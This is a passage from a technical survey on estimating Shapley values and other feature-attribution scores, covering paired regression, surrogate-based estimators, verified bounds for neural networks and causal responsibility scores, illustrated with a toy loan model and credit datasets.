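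This also explains why paired regression can give exact scores. Suppose a garage and a good location together add a bonus of $2,000 beyond what each adds alone. Each feature's Shapley value includes half of the bonus. If we subtract $1,000 for each feature present, the remainder is $0 with both features, $0 with neither and −$1,000 with exactly one, so it is even. Therefore, if a game has no interactions among more than two features, its odd part is additive, and a paired regression gives the exact scores as soon as the pairs determine a unique fit. Mayer and Wüthrich prove this for KernelSHAP. They also prove that one ordering and its reverse are enough for ordering sampling, as the SHAP library's manual had asserted. Both methods need at least 2n evaluations of v, and both results assume that these values are exact.

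The toy lender falls just outside this case because it has a three-way interaction. Besides the additive terms, its odd part contains a term equal to −1/64 if S has one or three members and +1/64 otherwise. The additive terms alone would give scores of 45/96, 9/96 and 9/96, and the extra term lowers each by 1/96. A regression on odd functions could also fit such terms, but 50 features have 19,600 triples, so it would first have to find the few that matter.

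Each pair takes two evaluations, so for a fixed number of evaluations, pairing halves the number of independent draws and doubles the variance it doesn't remove. It therefore helps averaging methods such as Adalina only if the even part causes more of the variance than the odd part. The table shows the contrast with regression for the toy lender, giving the expected total squared error for a large number m of evaluations.

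| Method | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Adalina | 0.21/m | 0.38/m |
| Regression | 0.026/m | 0.005/m |

Pairing increases Adalina's error because most of this game is additive and therefore odd. But it cuts the regression's error by a factor of five, because the regression has already removed the additive part and the remainder is mostly even.

### Experiments

Musco and Witter tested the methods on eight datasets from the SHAP library, four with 4 to 12 features and the rest with more. They trained tree ensembles, for which a fast algorithm computes the exact scores, and used budgets from 5n to 160n evaluations with 100 runs each. The table gives the mean squared error as a fraction of Σφᵢ² for a budget of 10n. It omits the smallest dataset, where this budget covers every coalition.

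| Dataset | KernelSHAP, unpaired | KernelSHAP, SHAP library | Ordering sampling, SHAP library | Leverage SHAP, unpaired | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (n = 8) | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0013 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetes (n = 10) | 0.059 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.033 | 0.0023 |
| Adult (n = 12) | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0132 | 0.043 | 0.0042 |
| Correlated | 0.047 | 0.0117 | 0.0119 | 0.031 | 0.0066 |
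| Independent | 0.027 | 0.0051 | 0.0053 | 0.016 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0057 | 0.033 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0291 | 0.067 | 0.0139 |

Pairing reduces the error more than leverage scores do. Adding pairing to plain KernelSHAP made the error 4 to 44 times smaller, while switching an unpaired regression from KernelSHAP's weights to leverage scores reduced it by less than a factor of three. Across datasets and budgets, Leverage SHAP had half the squared error of the library's KernelSHAP, which already uses pairing, so the typical error of a score was about 29% lower.

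They also added random noise to the coalition values. Estimating each v(S) from a few background inputs introduces this kind of noise. Leverage SHAP kept its lead at low and moderate noise. At the highest levels the noise dominated, and the library's KernelSHAP was sometimes slightly better.

Chen and colleagues also used tree ensembles, on eight tabular datasets with up to 101 features and two image datasets, MNIST (784 features) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). Budgets for the larger tabular datasets ranged from 1,000 to 500,000 evaluations. Regression tended to beat the averaging version of the same estimator, and the library's KernelSHAP usually fell between the two. Leverage scores did slightly better than the geometric mean and clearly better than KernelSHAP's weights, so the cases in which KernelSHAP is better in theory did not dominate here. But on MNIST the library's KernelSHAP ranked the features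 very accurately, possibly because it begins with the coalitions of size 1 and n − 1.

### When regression beats averaging

The variance formulas of Chen and colleagues give a direct comparison for large samples. With leverage sampling, no pairing and the T/n subtraction, the expected squared error of averaging is

1 + (n − 2) / ((n − 1) · γ)

times that of regression. This is never below 1. For the toy lender it is 4.6. Musco and Witter measured γ on their small datasets and found medians of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.40 for California, Diabetes and Adult, so regression should have between a third and a quarter of averaging's error there. When they built artificial games with larger γ, the error of every regression method rose.

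For games far from additive, the ratio approaches 1 and the advantage disappears. Other averaging methods can then be better. For example, with the lender who refuses anyone with at least six of ten warning signs, Stratified SVARM gives exact Shapley values after its warm-up, while the regression still needs more samples to average out its residuals.

The budget also matters, because with fewer than n − 1 draws the fit is never unique, whereas a single ordering gives an unbiased estimate of every score. The formula also doesn't cover ordering sampling, which averages differences instead of values. In the table above, the library's ordering sampling beat its KernelSHAP on two of the seven datasets and nearly matched it on three others. Leverage SHAP had the lowest mean error on all seven, but on NHANES its margin over ordering sampling was only 11%, and ordering sampling did better in the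 most accurate quarter of runs.

The guarantee limits only the total squared error, so a single score can still be far off. If 100 features had scores of equal size, Leverage SHAP's mean error of 0.0139 on Communities could mean that every score is off by 12%, or that one is off by 118% and the rest are exact.

Regression can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If the toy lender has an irrelevant fourth feature, x4, and the sampled pairs are {1}, {2} and {3} with their complements, the fit gives x1 a score of 7/16 and x2 and x3 1/16 each. These add up to 9/16, so the constraint assigns the missing 1/16 to x4. Ordering sampling would give x4 its true score of zero. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a related advantage, which they call additive recovery, holds for paired ordering sampling over paired KernelSHAP, and they lean towards ordering sampling for this reason.

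They show that KernelSHAP's estimates are approximately normally distributed for large m and give a formula for each feature's standard error. In a game with four players, the formula matched the observed spread with 256 or more draws. But that game has only 14 coalitions to sample, so 256 draws cover each one about 18 times on average. The test does not show how accurate the formula is when the draws cover only a tiny fraction of the coalitions, which is when people need to sample.

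## Surrogate models, and checks against exact scores

Regression works well when an additive formula predicts most of v, because only the part the formula fails to predict causes sampling error. Any function g that predicts v(S) from the members of S, additive or not, can serve as a surrogate, as long as its exact scores are quick to compute.

### Scoring the surrogate and sampling the remainder

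Since v is the sum of g and the remainder v − g, its scores are the sums of theirs:

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g).

One can compute the first term exactly and estimate only the second by sampling. Statisticians call g a control variate, a known quantity that they subtract before sampling and add back afterwards.

For the toy lender, let g(S) be 1 if S contains x1 and 1/2 if it doesn't. This is a decision tree with a single split, and its scores are 1/2, 0 and 0. The remainder is −1/8 for the empty coalition, −1/4 for {1} and zero for the other six coalitions. The remainder's scores are −1/24, 1/12 and 1/12. Adding the two sets of scores gives 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, as before.

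Larger trees are also easy to score, one leaf at a time. Suppose a coalition reaches a leaf with value c exactly when it contains all of r required features and none of ℓ forbidden ones. Each required feature then scores c · (r − 1)! ℓ!/(r + ℓ)!, where the factor multiplying c is the chance that the feature arrives after the other required features and before all the forbidden ones. Each forbidden feature scores −c · r! (ℓ − 1)!/(r + ℓ)!. Adding a feature's scores across all the leaves gives its score for the tree.

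Sampling the remainder can take far fewer queries. For 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality required 5,348 orderings when the credits had a range of 2, and this number grows with the square of the range. If g is always within 0.05 of v, the credits for the remainder lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range of 0.2, and 54 orderings are enough.

The remainder's range is unknown for a black box. If we know only that v and g both lie between 0 and 1, the credits could be anywhere from −2 to 2, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 21,391 orderings, four times as many as without a surrogate. With the same range of 4, an empirical Bernstein bound requires only about 1,700 orderings if the observed variance is close to zero.

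A surrogate for v also can't predict the noise from random background inputs. When one query with a random background replaces each v(S), even a perfect g would remove only 1.4% of the variance for x1 in the toy lender. The full benefit therefore requires exact values of v(S), computed with a fixed baseline or by averaging over a small table.

### Fitting and correcting on separate samples

The estimate is unbiased for any surrogate g chosen before drawing the correction samples, because the scores of g are exact and the sampled part is an unbiased estimate of the remainder's scores. A bad surrogate only increases the variance.

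This argument fails if the same samples are used for both purposes. Suppose someone evaluates {1} and {2,3} for the toy lender and fits a tree that returns 3/4 with x1 and 1/2 without it. The tree matches both values, so the remainders and the correction are all zero. The estimate for x1 is then 1/4, a little over half its true score. A fresh sample such as {1,2}, where v is 1 but the tree predicts 3/4, would have revealed the error.

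Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) present Regression MSR in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. The method avoids this bias without permanently setting aside any samples.

1. Sample coalitions, evaluate them and divide them into k groups.
2. For each group, fit a surrogate to the samples in all the other groups and compute its exact scores.
3. Estimate the remainder's scores on the group left out, using maximum sample reuse, and add them to the surrogate's scores.
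4. Average the k results.

This is called cross-fitting. The variance now depends on the squared remainder instead of on v(S)².

The guarantee requires k²n/(εδ) evaluations. With probability 1 − δ, the total squared error is then at most ε times a weighted sum of squared remainders for the worst of the k surrogates. For 50 features and remainders of at most 0.05, guaranteeing a typical error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 610 evaluations for k = 2 and 15,300 for k = 10, using the sampling probabilities that Witter and colleagues recommend. They nevertheless use k = 10 in their experiments, because each surrogate is then trained on 90% of the samples.

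With k = 1, the method fits and corrects on the same samples. For an additive surrogate with Shapley weights, this makes the correction always zero and the method identical to Leverage SHAP. Cross-fitting makes little difference to accuracy for additive surrogates. For trees, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 comparisons. Reusing the samples typically made the error 1.8 times larger, but was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster.

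The experiments used eight datasets and 40 evaluations per feature. Averaged over the datasets, the squared error with tree surrogates (Tree MSR) was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than ordering sampling's. Compared with Leverage SHAP's, the error was 31 times lower on the Adult income data and 11% lower on a dataset with independent features, but 50% higher on real-estate data, where both methods were almost exact. With few evaluations, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP does better.

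For a dozen scores that weight coalition sizes differently, including Banzhaf values, the mean error was 390 times lower than that of the best earlier method. Additive surrogates alone made the error about 70 times lower, and trees reduced it by a further factor of 5.5.

### Choosing the sampling probabilities and the surrogate together

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that most of the estimators described so far use a surrogate, whether or not anyone chose one. Suppose a method draws coalition S with probability q(S), and feature i's score gives v(S) the weight ρ(S), which is positive if S contains i and negative otherwise. Up to a smaller remainder, the method's error is an average over the draws of

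(ρ(S)/q(S)) · (v(S) − h(S)) + φᵢ(h) − φᵢ(v),

where h is the surrogate. The leading part of the mean squared error is the variance of this expression divided by the number of draws.

In Covert and Lee's unbiased variant of KernelSHAP, h is zero. In methods that average within groups of coalitions, such as Stratified SVARM, dividing by the actual number of draws in each group has the same effect, to leading order, as subtracting the group's mean. In regression methods, h is the best fit.

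For a given h, the variance is lowest when q(S) is proportional to the absolute value of ρ(S)(v(S) − h(S)), so the method mostly draws coalitions that the surrogate gets wrong. The table gives the variance of a single draw for x1 in the toy lender, with the one-split tree above as the surrogate.

| | All eight coalitions equally likely | Best probabilities for x1 |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 2.08 | 1.68 |
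| One-split tree | 0.068 | 0.014 |

Better sampling probabilities alone reduce the variance by only a fifth. Once the surrogate is subtracted, they reduce the variance by a factor of almost five, because only two coalitions still have a nonzero remainder.

In practice, one has to find out where the surrogate is wrong. EASE, the estimator that Liu and colleagues propose, uses some evaluations for a pilot sample, fits a first surrogate, and chooses the sampling probabilities based on that surrogate's errors. It then draws new coalitions and makes a cross-fitted correction, with a surrogate chosen to minimize the estimated leading error. Liu and colleagues report lower errors than existing methods for the same number of evaluations. They also prove that their error formula, which is an approximation, is accurate for representative estimators once the number of draws is of order n times a power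 of log n.

### Pairs of features and larger inputs

The same identity applies to interaction scores, which measure how much features contribute together beyond their separate contributions. For features i and j and a coalition S without them, the interaction is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

For x2 and x3 in the toy lender, this is −1/8 if S is empty and −1/4 if S is {1}. Their Shapley interaction score is the average, −3/16. It is negative because either feature alone can make the OR true.

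Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduce ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. The method fits an ensemble of trees to sampled coalitions, computes the ensemble's exact interaction scores leaf by leaf, and optionally adds a sampled correction. The correction reliably helps for scores of single features, but not for interactions. For groups of k ≥ 2 features out of n, its variance can grow like nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of evaluations. With 50 features and 10,000 evaluations, that ratio is 0.005 for pairs and 0.25 for triples. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of evaluations is far above nᵏ⁻¹. Their variance theorem does not strictly apply to ProxySHAP, which uses the same samples for fitting and correcting, but they found that reusing the samples improved accuracy.

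Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier interaction methods, often by orders of magnitude, and it remained usable with more than 1,000 features. One test used CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption matches an image, with image patches and words as the 60 to 72 features. With 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than the two alternatives, judged by how the rating changed when inputs were added or removed in order of importance. The correction made the computation about ten times slower without improving the result.

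For a language model, the features can be segments of the prompt, and v(S) is the output with the segments outside S masked. Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX for such inputs in 2025. It also fits trees to the sampled values, but it keeps only the most influential terms of the fitted function and makes no correction. Witter and colleagues note that it does better than KernelSHAP up to about five evaluations per feature and worse with more. For a document of 500 segments, the crossover is at about 2,500 model calls, and many users will not be able to run more than that.

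### Surrogates without a correction

A lender that has to explain millions of decisions may not want to sample coalitions for each one. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, approximate the model f once and reuse the approximation for every applicant. Their method, FourierShap, requires features that are 0 or 1, so users have to divide a continuous feature such as income into bands. Any function of n such features is a weighted sum of 2ⁿ Fourier terms, each of which equals 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of features in a particular set are 1. The SHAP scores of a single term have a simple formula, so the scores of a model with few terms are quick to compute.

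A function of 50 features that involves only single features and pairs needs at most 1,276 of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible terms. Ensembles of shallow trees also need few terms, and the representation is exact for them but approximate for neural networks. Gorji and colleagues justify the approximation by spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn functions in which only a few features interact at a time. The theory of spectral bias mostly concerns extremely wide networks, and the evidence for ordinary ones is experimental.

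If the surrogate is within η of the model on every input, no score is off by more than 2η. A small average error does not guarantee accurate scores. For example, suppose a lender refuses only applicants with all 50 warning signs. Each Fourier term has a weight of only 2⁻⁵⁰, so a sparse approximation drops them all and predicts that everyone gets the loan. It is wrong about only one possible applicant in 10¹⁵, but that applicant is the only one who will ask for an explanation of a refusal. All 50 of that applicant's scores come out as zero instead of 1/50. One query to the model exposes this error, because the scores should add up to f(x) minus the mean output, but the check misses errors that cancel out.

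FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, also does not take the function to be scored as an input. It trains a neural network that takes an applicant's features and returns all n scores at once. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through this network, but there is no bound on the error for any particular applicant.

Such scores can still be a useful starting point. The additive game that gives each feature its predicted score has exactly those scores as its Shapley values, so one can use it as g and estimate the remainder by sampling for the applicants who matter most.

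| Method | What its accuracy relies on | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Regression MSR with cross-fitting | Correcting each surrogate on samples it was not fitted to | Bias towards the surrogate's scores |
| EASE | Enough draws for the leading error term to dominate | The chosen design may be a poor one |
| ProxySHAP with correction | Enough evaluations for the size of the groups | The correction adds more noise than it removes bias |
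| ProxySPEX, or ProxySHAP without correction | Trees that predict v well for coalitions nobody evaluated | Bias of unknown size |
| FourierShap | A model with few important Fourier terms | Bias for every applicant whom the missing terms affect |
| FastSHAP | New applicants who resemble the training data | Error of unknown size |

### Measuring the true error

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact scores, which are usually unavailable for the models people want to explain. Researchers therefore test estimators on models whose exact scores are known. Witter and colleagues used neural networks for datasets with fewer than 30 features, where they could evaluate every coalition, and random forests for the others. Thies and colleagues stopped enumerating coalitions at 25 features and used tree models, graph networks with a special exact algorithm, and artificial games built from known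 parts for larger inputs.

Both kinds of test can mislead. With 12 features, 40 evaluations per feature cover 12% of all coalitions, but with 50 features they cover only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰%. Tree models allow much larger tests, but a tree surrogate has an advantage when the explained model is also made of trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP also did well on transformers and other non-tree models. But they had no exact scores for CLIP, so they could only measure how well the explanations predicted the model's behavior.

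### Certain bounds from a network's weights

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, compute exact scores for some larger neural networks. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, borrows from neural-network verification, which proves that a network's output stays within certain limits for a whole range of inputs. For example, if a and b are between 0 and 1, then 2a − b is between −1 and 2, and a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero outputs something between 0 and 2. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the final output. (VeriSHAP uses a more refined version that produces tighter limits.)

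The algorithm applies these limits to whole sets of coalitions, called branches. A branch contains all coalitions that include certain features and exclude certain others, while the remaining features may be either included or excluded.

1. Start with one branch that contains every coalition without feature i.
2. For each branch, find lower and upper limits on the marginal contribution of i.
3. Multiply the limits by the total Shapley weight of the branch and add up the results. The true score must lie between the two sums.
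4. Split the branch that contributes most to the gap, by including an undecided feature in one half and excluding it from the other. Then return to step 2.

If s features are already settled on a branch, with r of them included, the branch's total weight is 1/((s + 1) · C(s,r)), so there is no need to list its coalitions.

For x1 in the toy lender, all contributions lie between 3/8 and 1/2, so the score does too. Splitting on x2 gives two branches of weight 1/2. With x2 included, the contribution is always 1/2, so that branch needs no more splitting. With x2 excluded, the contribution is still between 3/8 and 1/2, which puts the overall score between 7/16 and 1/2. Splitting that branch on x3 gives the exact score, 11/24. This example assumes the limits on each branch are exact, which they rarely are at first for a real network.

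The method saves time when the contribution is constant over large branches. For a linear model, it finishes at the first step. In the worst case, it has to split until every branch holds a single coalition, as the hardness results suggest.

The largest exact result was for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 blocks, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ coalitions. VeriSHAP found the exact scores in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant across many of these coalitions. The tabular tests averaged over 100 background inputs and had a time limit of 600 seconds.

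| Dataset | Features | Every score within 10% of the output | Every score within 1% of the output | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Automobile | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | 37 s | 322 s | Not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | 269 s | Not reached | Not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | Not reached | Not reached |

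Enumerating all coalitions took 9 seconds for the German data but ran out of memory above 20 features. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, VeriSHAP could not reach the 10% level. This level is imprecise for small scores because it is a percentage of the network's output, not of the score. With 60 features, many scores may be well below 10% of the output, and the bounds then do not determine their signs.

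The networks were small. The main one for the mushroom data had one hidden layer of eight units, and the one for the automobile data had two layers of 32. When Boetius and colleagues trained larger networks on the mushroom data, running time grew only in proportion to network size, but those networks probably learned much the same simple rule. Replacing the piecewise-linear units with tanh units, which are smooth, raised the time for exact scores from 25 to 670 seconds.

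Boetius and colleagues used these exact scores to test the sampling estimators on networks for which enumeration is infeasible. Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, and additive surrogates with cross-fitting performed about the same as Leverage SHAP. Tree MSR had an advantage on some datasets but not on others, so its large average gains in earlier tests may not carry over to neural networks with more features.

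A single run of a sampling estimator was still much faster than VeriSHAP. But it came with no indication of its own error, and repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to see the spread took 346 seconds on the mushroom data. (Ten repetitions would already give a rough idea, though no number of repetitions reveals a bias.)

VeriSHAP needs the network's weights because it computes bounds for every layer. A bank could use it to check the scores it sends to applicants, but a regulator with only query access could not. If the regulator knows only that the outputs lie between 0 and 1, bounding a single score with certainty to within 0.05 takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ queries for 50 features and a fixed baseline. The regulator therefore has to rely on statistical evidence, such as a surrogate's error on coalitions that weren't used to fit it.

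## Sampling schemes for causal scores

COUNTER is the average effect of redrawing one feature, so sampling can estimate it like any other mean. RESP and responsibility also depend on the size of the smallest valid contingency set, which requires a search to find. Random sampling can find a valid set but cannot rule out a smaller one.

### Estimating COUNTER

Under the product distribution, COUNTER needs one query for each value of the feature, so a feature with ten values takes ten queries and no sampling.

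Sampling helps when a feature has too many values to list, such as income recorded to the cent. One draws the feature's value from the population, leaves the other features as they are, queries f and averages the outputs. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 queries are enough to keep the error within ε = 0.05, with a failure probability of at most δ = 0.05. If the guarantee has to hold for 23 features at once, 1,365 queries per feature are enough.

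The same method estimates RESP for any given contingency, since RESP(i; Γ, w) is the same kind of average, taken from a different starting input and divided by 1 + |Γ|. Finding the right Γ and w is the difficult part.

### The cost of the search

Suppose a model has 23 features with ten values each. Testing one contingency set of size 3 requires trying all 1,000 settings of its features and, for each setting, all ten values of the feature being scored. The other 22 features form 1,540 such sets.

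| Size of contingency set | Sets | Queries for one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 22 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 231 | 231,000 |
| 3 | 1,540 | 15,400,000 |
| 4 | 7,315 | 731,500,000 |

At a thousand queries per second, searching up to size 3 takes more than four hours per feature, and searching up to size 4 takes more than eight days. Storing the outputs reduces the number of queries, because an input that differs from x in four features can be used to score all four. Searching up to size 3 for all 23 features then takes about 59 million distinct queries instead of 360 million.

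Bertossi and colleagues measured the running time on credit-card transactions with 30 features, using contingency sets of at most one feature. They had to group the continuous values into buckets. Scoring the 846 transactions that the model had flagged as fraud took less than four minutes with ten buckets per feature and about 11 hours with 500. The top-ranked features hardly changed, so coarse buckets may be a good way to shorten the search.

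Replacing the exact averages with sampled ones biases the RESP score upward, because RESP takes the largest score among the contingencies of the chosen size. Suppose all 220 contingencies of size 1 lead to an acceptance half the time, so the true RESP score is 1/4. If each average is estimated from 100 draws, the largest of the 220 estimates will typically be about 0.64, which gives a RESP score of 0.32. Re-estimating the average for the selected contingency with fresh draws removes this bias.

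### Why sampling alone cannot approximate RESP

Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a certain warning sign, and also everyone born in a certain country, which one person in a thousand comes from. An applicant meets both conditions. Redrawing the birthplace never undoes the refusal, so birthplace has a COUNTER score of zero and the search moves on to contingency sets of size 1. With the warning sign removed, the lender still refuses the applicant, but redrawing the birthplace now leads to acceptance 99.9% of the time. The RESP score of birthplace is therefore 0.999/2.

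A rival lender follows the same rules but accepts everyone from Luxembourg, where one person in a million was born. The COUNTER score of birthplace is then 0.000001. Since this isn't zero, the search stops, and the RESP score is also 0.000001.

The two lenders differ only in how they treat people from Luxembourg who have the warning sign. Someone who draws birthplaces at random from the population will almost certainly see the same outputs from both lenders and so report the same score. They need at least 500,000 draws to get within 0.2 of each lender's true score with probability 3/4. If one person in a billion came from Luxembourg, they would need 500 million. No fixed number of draws gives an additive guarantee for every population, whereas 738 draws are always enough for COUNTER, and 2,952 orderings are always enough for a Shapley value.

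A list of all the countries solves the problem in this example, because one can query each country. But the same jump can occur at every later stage of the search. Before moving from combinations of size 3 to size 4, one has to know that all 15.4 million combinations of size 3 give exactly zero.

One could also change the definition to treat any score below, say, 0.01 as zero. The jump then occurs at 0.01 instead of zero, and a moderate number of draws is usually enough to determine which side of it a score is on. Scores very close to 0.01 would still be hard to classify.

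Two queries are enough to prove that a contingency set works. If the set has k features, the responsibility of the feature being scored is at least 1/(1+k). Its RESP score could still be almost anything, because a smaller set with a tiny score would take precedence.

There is no comparable shortcut for proving that no set works. If someone tries 10,000 random combinations of size 3 and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all such combinations would succeed. But up to about 4,600 combinations could still succeed, and a single one would be enough to determine the score's contingency size.

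### The credit-data experiment

In their main test of RESP, Bertossi and colleagues used loan data from a public challenge by the scoring company FICO. Their model groups the 23 features into ten themes, such as delinquency. It computes a risk for each theme by logistic regression, then combines the ten risks with another logistic regression. The model classified 1,020 of the 1,975 test applicants as high-risk, and they explained these results in three ways.

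- RESP, under the product distribution, with contingency sets of at most one feature. This left 101 applicants without an explanation.
- Exact SHAP scores, with the table of applicants as the whole population.
- A white-box explanation that Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and others had designed for this data in 2018. It takes the two themes that add most to the applicant's risk, and up to two features from each.

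They then compared the top four features from each method using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. The last row gives the calculated similarity for two sets of four features picked at random.

| Pair | Applicants with at least one shared feature | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| White-box and RESP | 86.8% | 0.276 |
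| White-box and SHAP | 88.5% | 0.213 |
| RESP and SHAP | Not reported | 0.263 |
| Random sets | 56% | 0.11 |

RESP explanations typically shared fewer than two features with the white-box explanation, so Bertossi and colleagues are too generous in describing the two as very close. For about 96% of the 919 applicants who got a RESP explanation, the two had at least one feature in common. But the typical similarity was below 0.33, which is the value for two sets of four features that share two.

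The white-box explanation is not a reliable standard either. For one applicant, it listed two delinquency features first, although changing either one alone would not have altered the result. Raising the applicant's external risk estimate from 61 to 81 would have altered it. The method ranks features by their contribution at their current values, so it doesn't account for how much a different value would help.

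SHAP never ranked the time since the last credit inquiry first, although both other methods ranked it first more often than any other feature. Bertossi and colleagues attribute this to the table of applicants. Good and bad outcomes were about equally common for each value of this feature, so it contributed almost nothing on its own. Once a coalition fixed several other features, too few rows matched for this feature to make a difference. They expect a better population model to remove the problem.

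Their appendix gives some reason for doubt, because KernelSHAP also rarely ranked this feature first, and it typically fills in missing features without looking for matching rows. KernelSHAP took 0.78 seconds per applicant, compared with 19.8 for the exact scores. For 58% of applicants, its top four features included at most two of the exact top four. Bertossi and colleagues attribute this mismatch to approximation error, but if KernelSHAP was computing interventional scores, some of the difference would remain even with unlimited samples.

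### Responsiveness scores

The external risk estimate was the second most common top feature for RESP, but applicants can't simply change it. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, use the same FICO data and mark this feature as unchangeable. They want explanations that help people get a different decision, so they score each feature by the share of allowed changes to it that would produce the desired prediction. Their tables also abbreviate this score as RESP, but it differs from the score by Bertossi and colleagues.

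The responsiveness score resembles COUNTER, since both measure the effect of changing one feature without a contingency set. COUNTER weights each value by how common it is in the population and includes the current value. The responsiveness score gives equal weight to every point the applicant could reach by changing the feature, and excludes the current one. It also accounts for accompanying changes in other features, such as the applicant getting older while building up a longer account history.

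In one example, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. The guarantor feature scores 1 because adding a guarantor always leads to approval, and age scores 0 because it can't be changed.

Further constraints can raise these scores, because each score is a share of the allowed changes. Cheon and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the scores upper bounds when the constraints include only indisputable limits. For example, if the applicant could afford to repay only one loan, two loans would be the only reachable number, and the score would rise from 2/3 to 1. Only scores of zero are reliable upper bounds, because if none of the allowed changes works, none will work after further restrictions.

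For discrete features, one can list every reachable point and compute the score exactly. For continuous features, Cheon and colleagues sample.

1. Propose a random change to the feature, along with changes to any features that depend on it.
2. Check that the result satisfies all the constraints, and discard it if it doesn't.
3. Repeat until there are N valid points, query the model on each and report the share with the desired prediction.

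The sample size N is set using the Agresti–Coull interval, an approximate confidence interval for proportions. For a margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this method requires at most 381 points, about half as many as Hoeffding's inequality.

One study used 500 points per feature and 99% confidence, and states that the interval's upper bound is at most 0.01 when no point succeeds. The study's formula actually gives an upper bound of about 0.016, and it is the margin on either side of the interval's center that is at most 0.01. A feature with a true score of 0.001 has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 500 draws, so sampling alone can't establish that an applicant has no way to change the decision.

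In their main experiments, Cheon and colleagues therefore used discrete features and exact scores. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 41.0% of refused applicants could reverse the decision by changing one feature, 36.8% had to change several, and 22.2% could not reverse it at all. For 77.3% of refused applicants, none of the four features with the highest SHAP scores was helpful.

That figure makes SHAP look worse than it is, because 59% of these applicants had no single feature that would help. SHAP listed a helpful feature for 22.7% of all refused applicants, which is 55% of those who had one. Explanations based on responsiveness scores list a helpful feature for every applicant who has one, by definition, because they list only features that would help.

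If every feature of an applicant scores zero, either the decision is fixed or the applicant has to change several features together, and we can't determine which from the scores. A positive score also doesn't indicate how the applicant should change the feature. One applicant in the study used 99% of their available credit and would have been approved after reducing this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least $581 less.

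### Searching in blocks

Chockler and colleagues approximate responsibility for image classifiers, where searching over individual pixels would be infeasible. Their tool, ReX, starts with large parts of the image and examines the important ones more closely. It then uses the resulting ranking to find a set of pixels that preserves the original classification when the tool masks the rest.

ReX checks this set by querying the classifier, so the set is certain to be sufficient, but it might not be the smallest such set. In the paper's experiments, the sets averaged 3% to 5% of the image, smaller than those from any other black-box tool tested. The method assumes that masking one pixel does not affect the others. The ReX paper argues that this is accurate for images, because covering part of a picture leaves the rest as it was. The assumption is less plausible for a loan applicant's age and length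 of credit history.

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) introduces B-ReX, a version of ReX for Boolean formulas.

1. Divide the features into a few blocks.
2. Query the model with different combinations of blocks masked.
3. For each block, find the smallest number k of other blocks that must be masked before masking this one changes the output. Give every feature in the block a score of 1/(1+k), or 0 if no combination works.
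4. Divide each block that has a positive score into smaller blocks and repeat.

The algorithm uses the scores found so far to choose the new blocks, aiming for roughly equal total responsibility in each. Features that seem unimportant therefore stay together, and important ones get separated sooner.

A round with four blocks needs at most 16 queries. Dividing 64 features into blocks of 16, then 4, then 1 takes at most 21 rounds, or 336 queries, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ways to mask the features individually.

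The toy lender refuses applicant (1,1,1). Suppose that masking sets a feature to 0 and that the blocks are {x1} and {x2, x3}. Masking either block turns the refusal into an acceptance, so all three features start with a score of 1. When the algorithm splits the second block, masking x2 changes the decision only if x3 is already masked, and vice versa. The scores of x2 and x3 drop to 1/2, and all three scores are now correct.

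If the blocks are {x1, x2} and {x3} instead, masking x3 alone changes nothing, and masking the other block already produces an acceptance. This leaves no contingency for x3, so it gets a score of 0 even though its true responsibility is 1/2, and the algorithm never returns to it. A single run does not reveal the error, but repeating the procedure with different blocks could.

To measure the accuracy of B-ReX, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues needed exact responsibilities. These are quick to compute for formulas in which each variable appears only once, such as the toy lender's. One pass from the variables to the output counts the changes needed to flip each part of the formula. A second pass, from the output back to the variables, adds up the changes needed elsewhere before a given variable matters. For other formulas, they went through the whole truth table.

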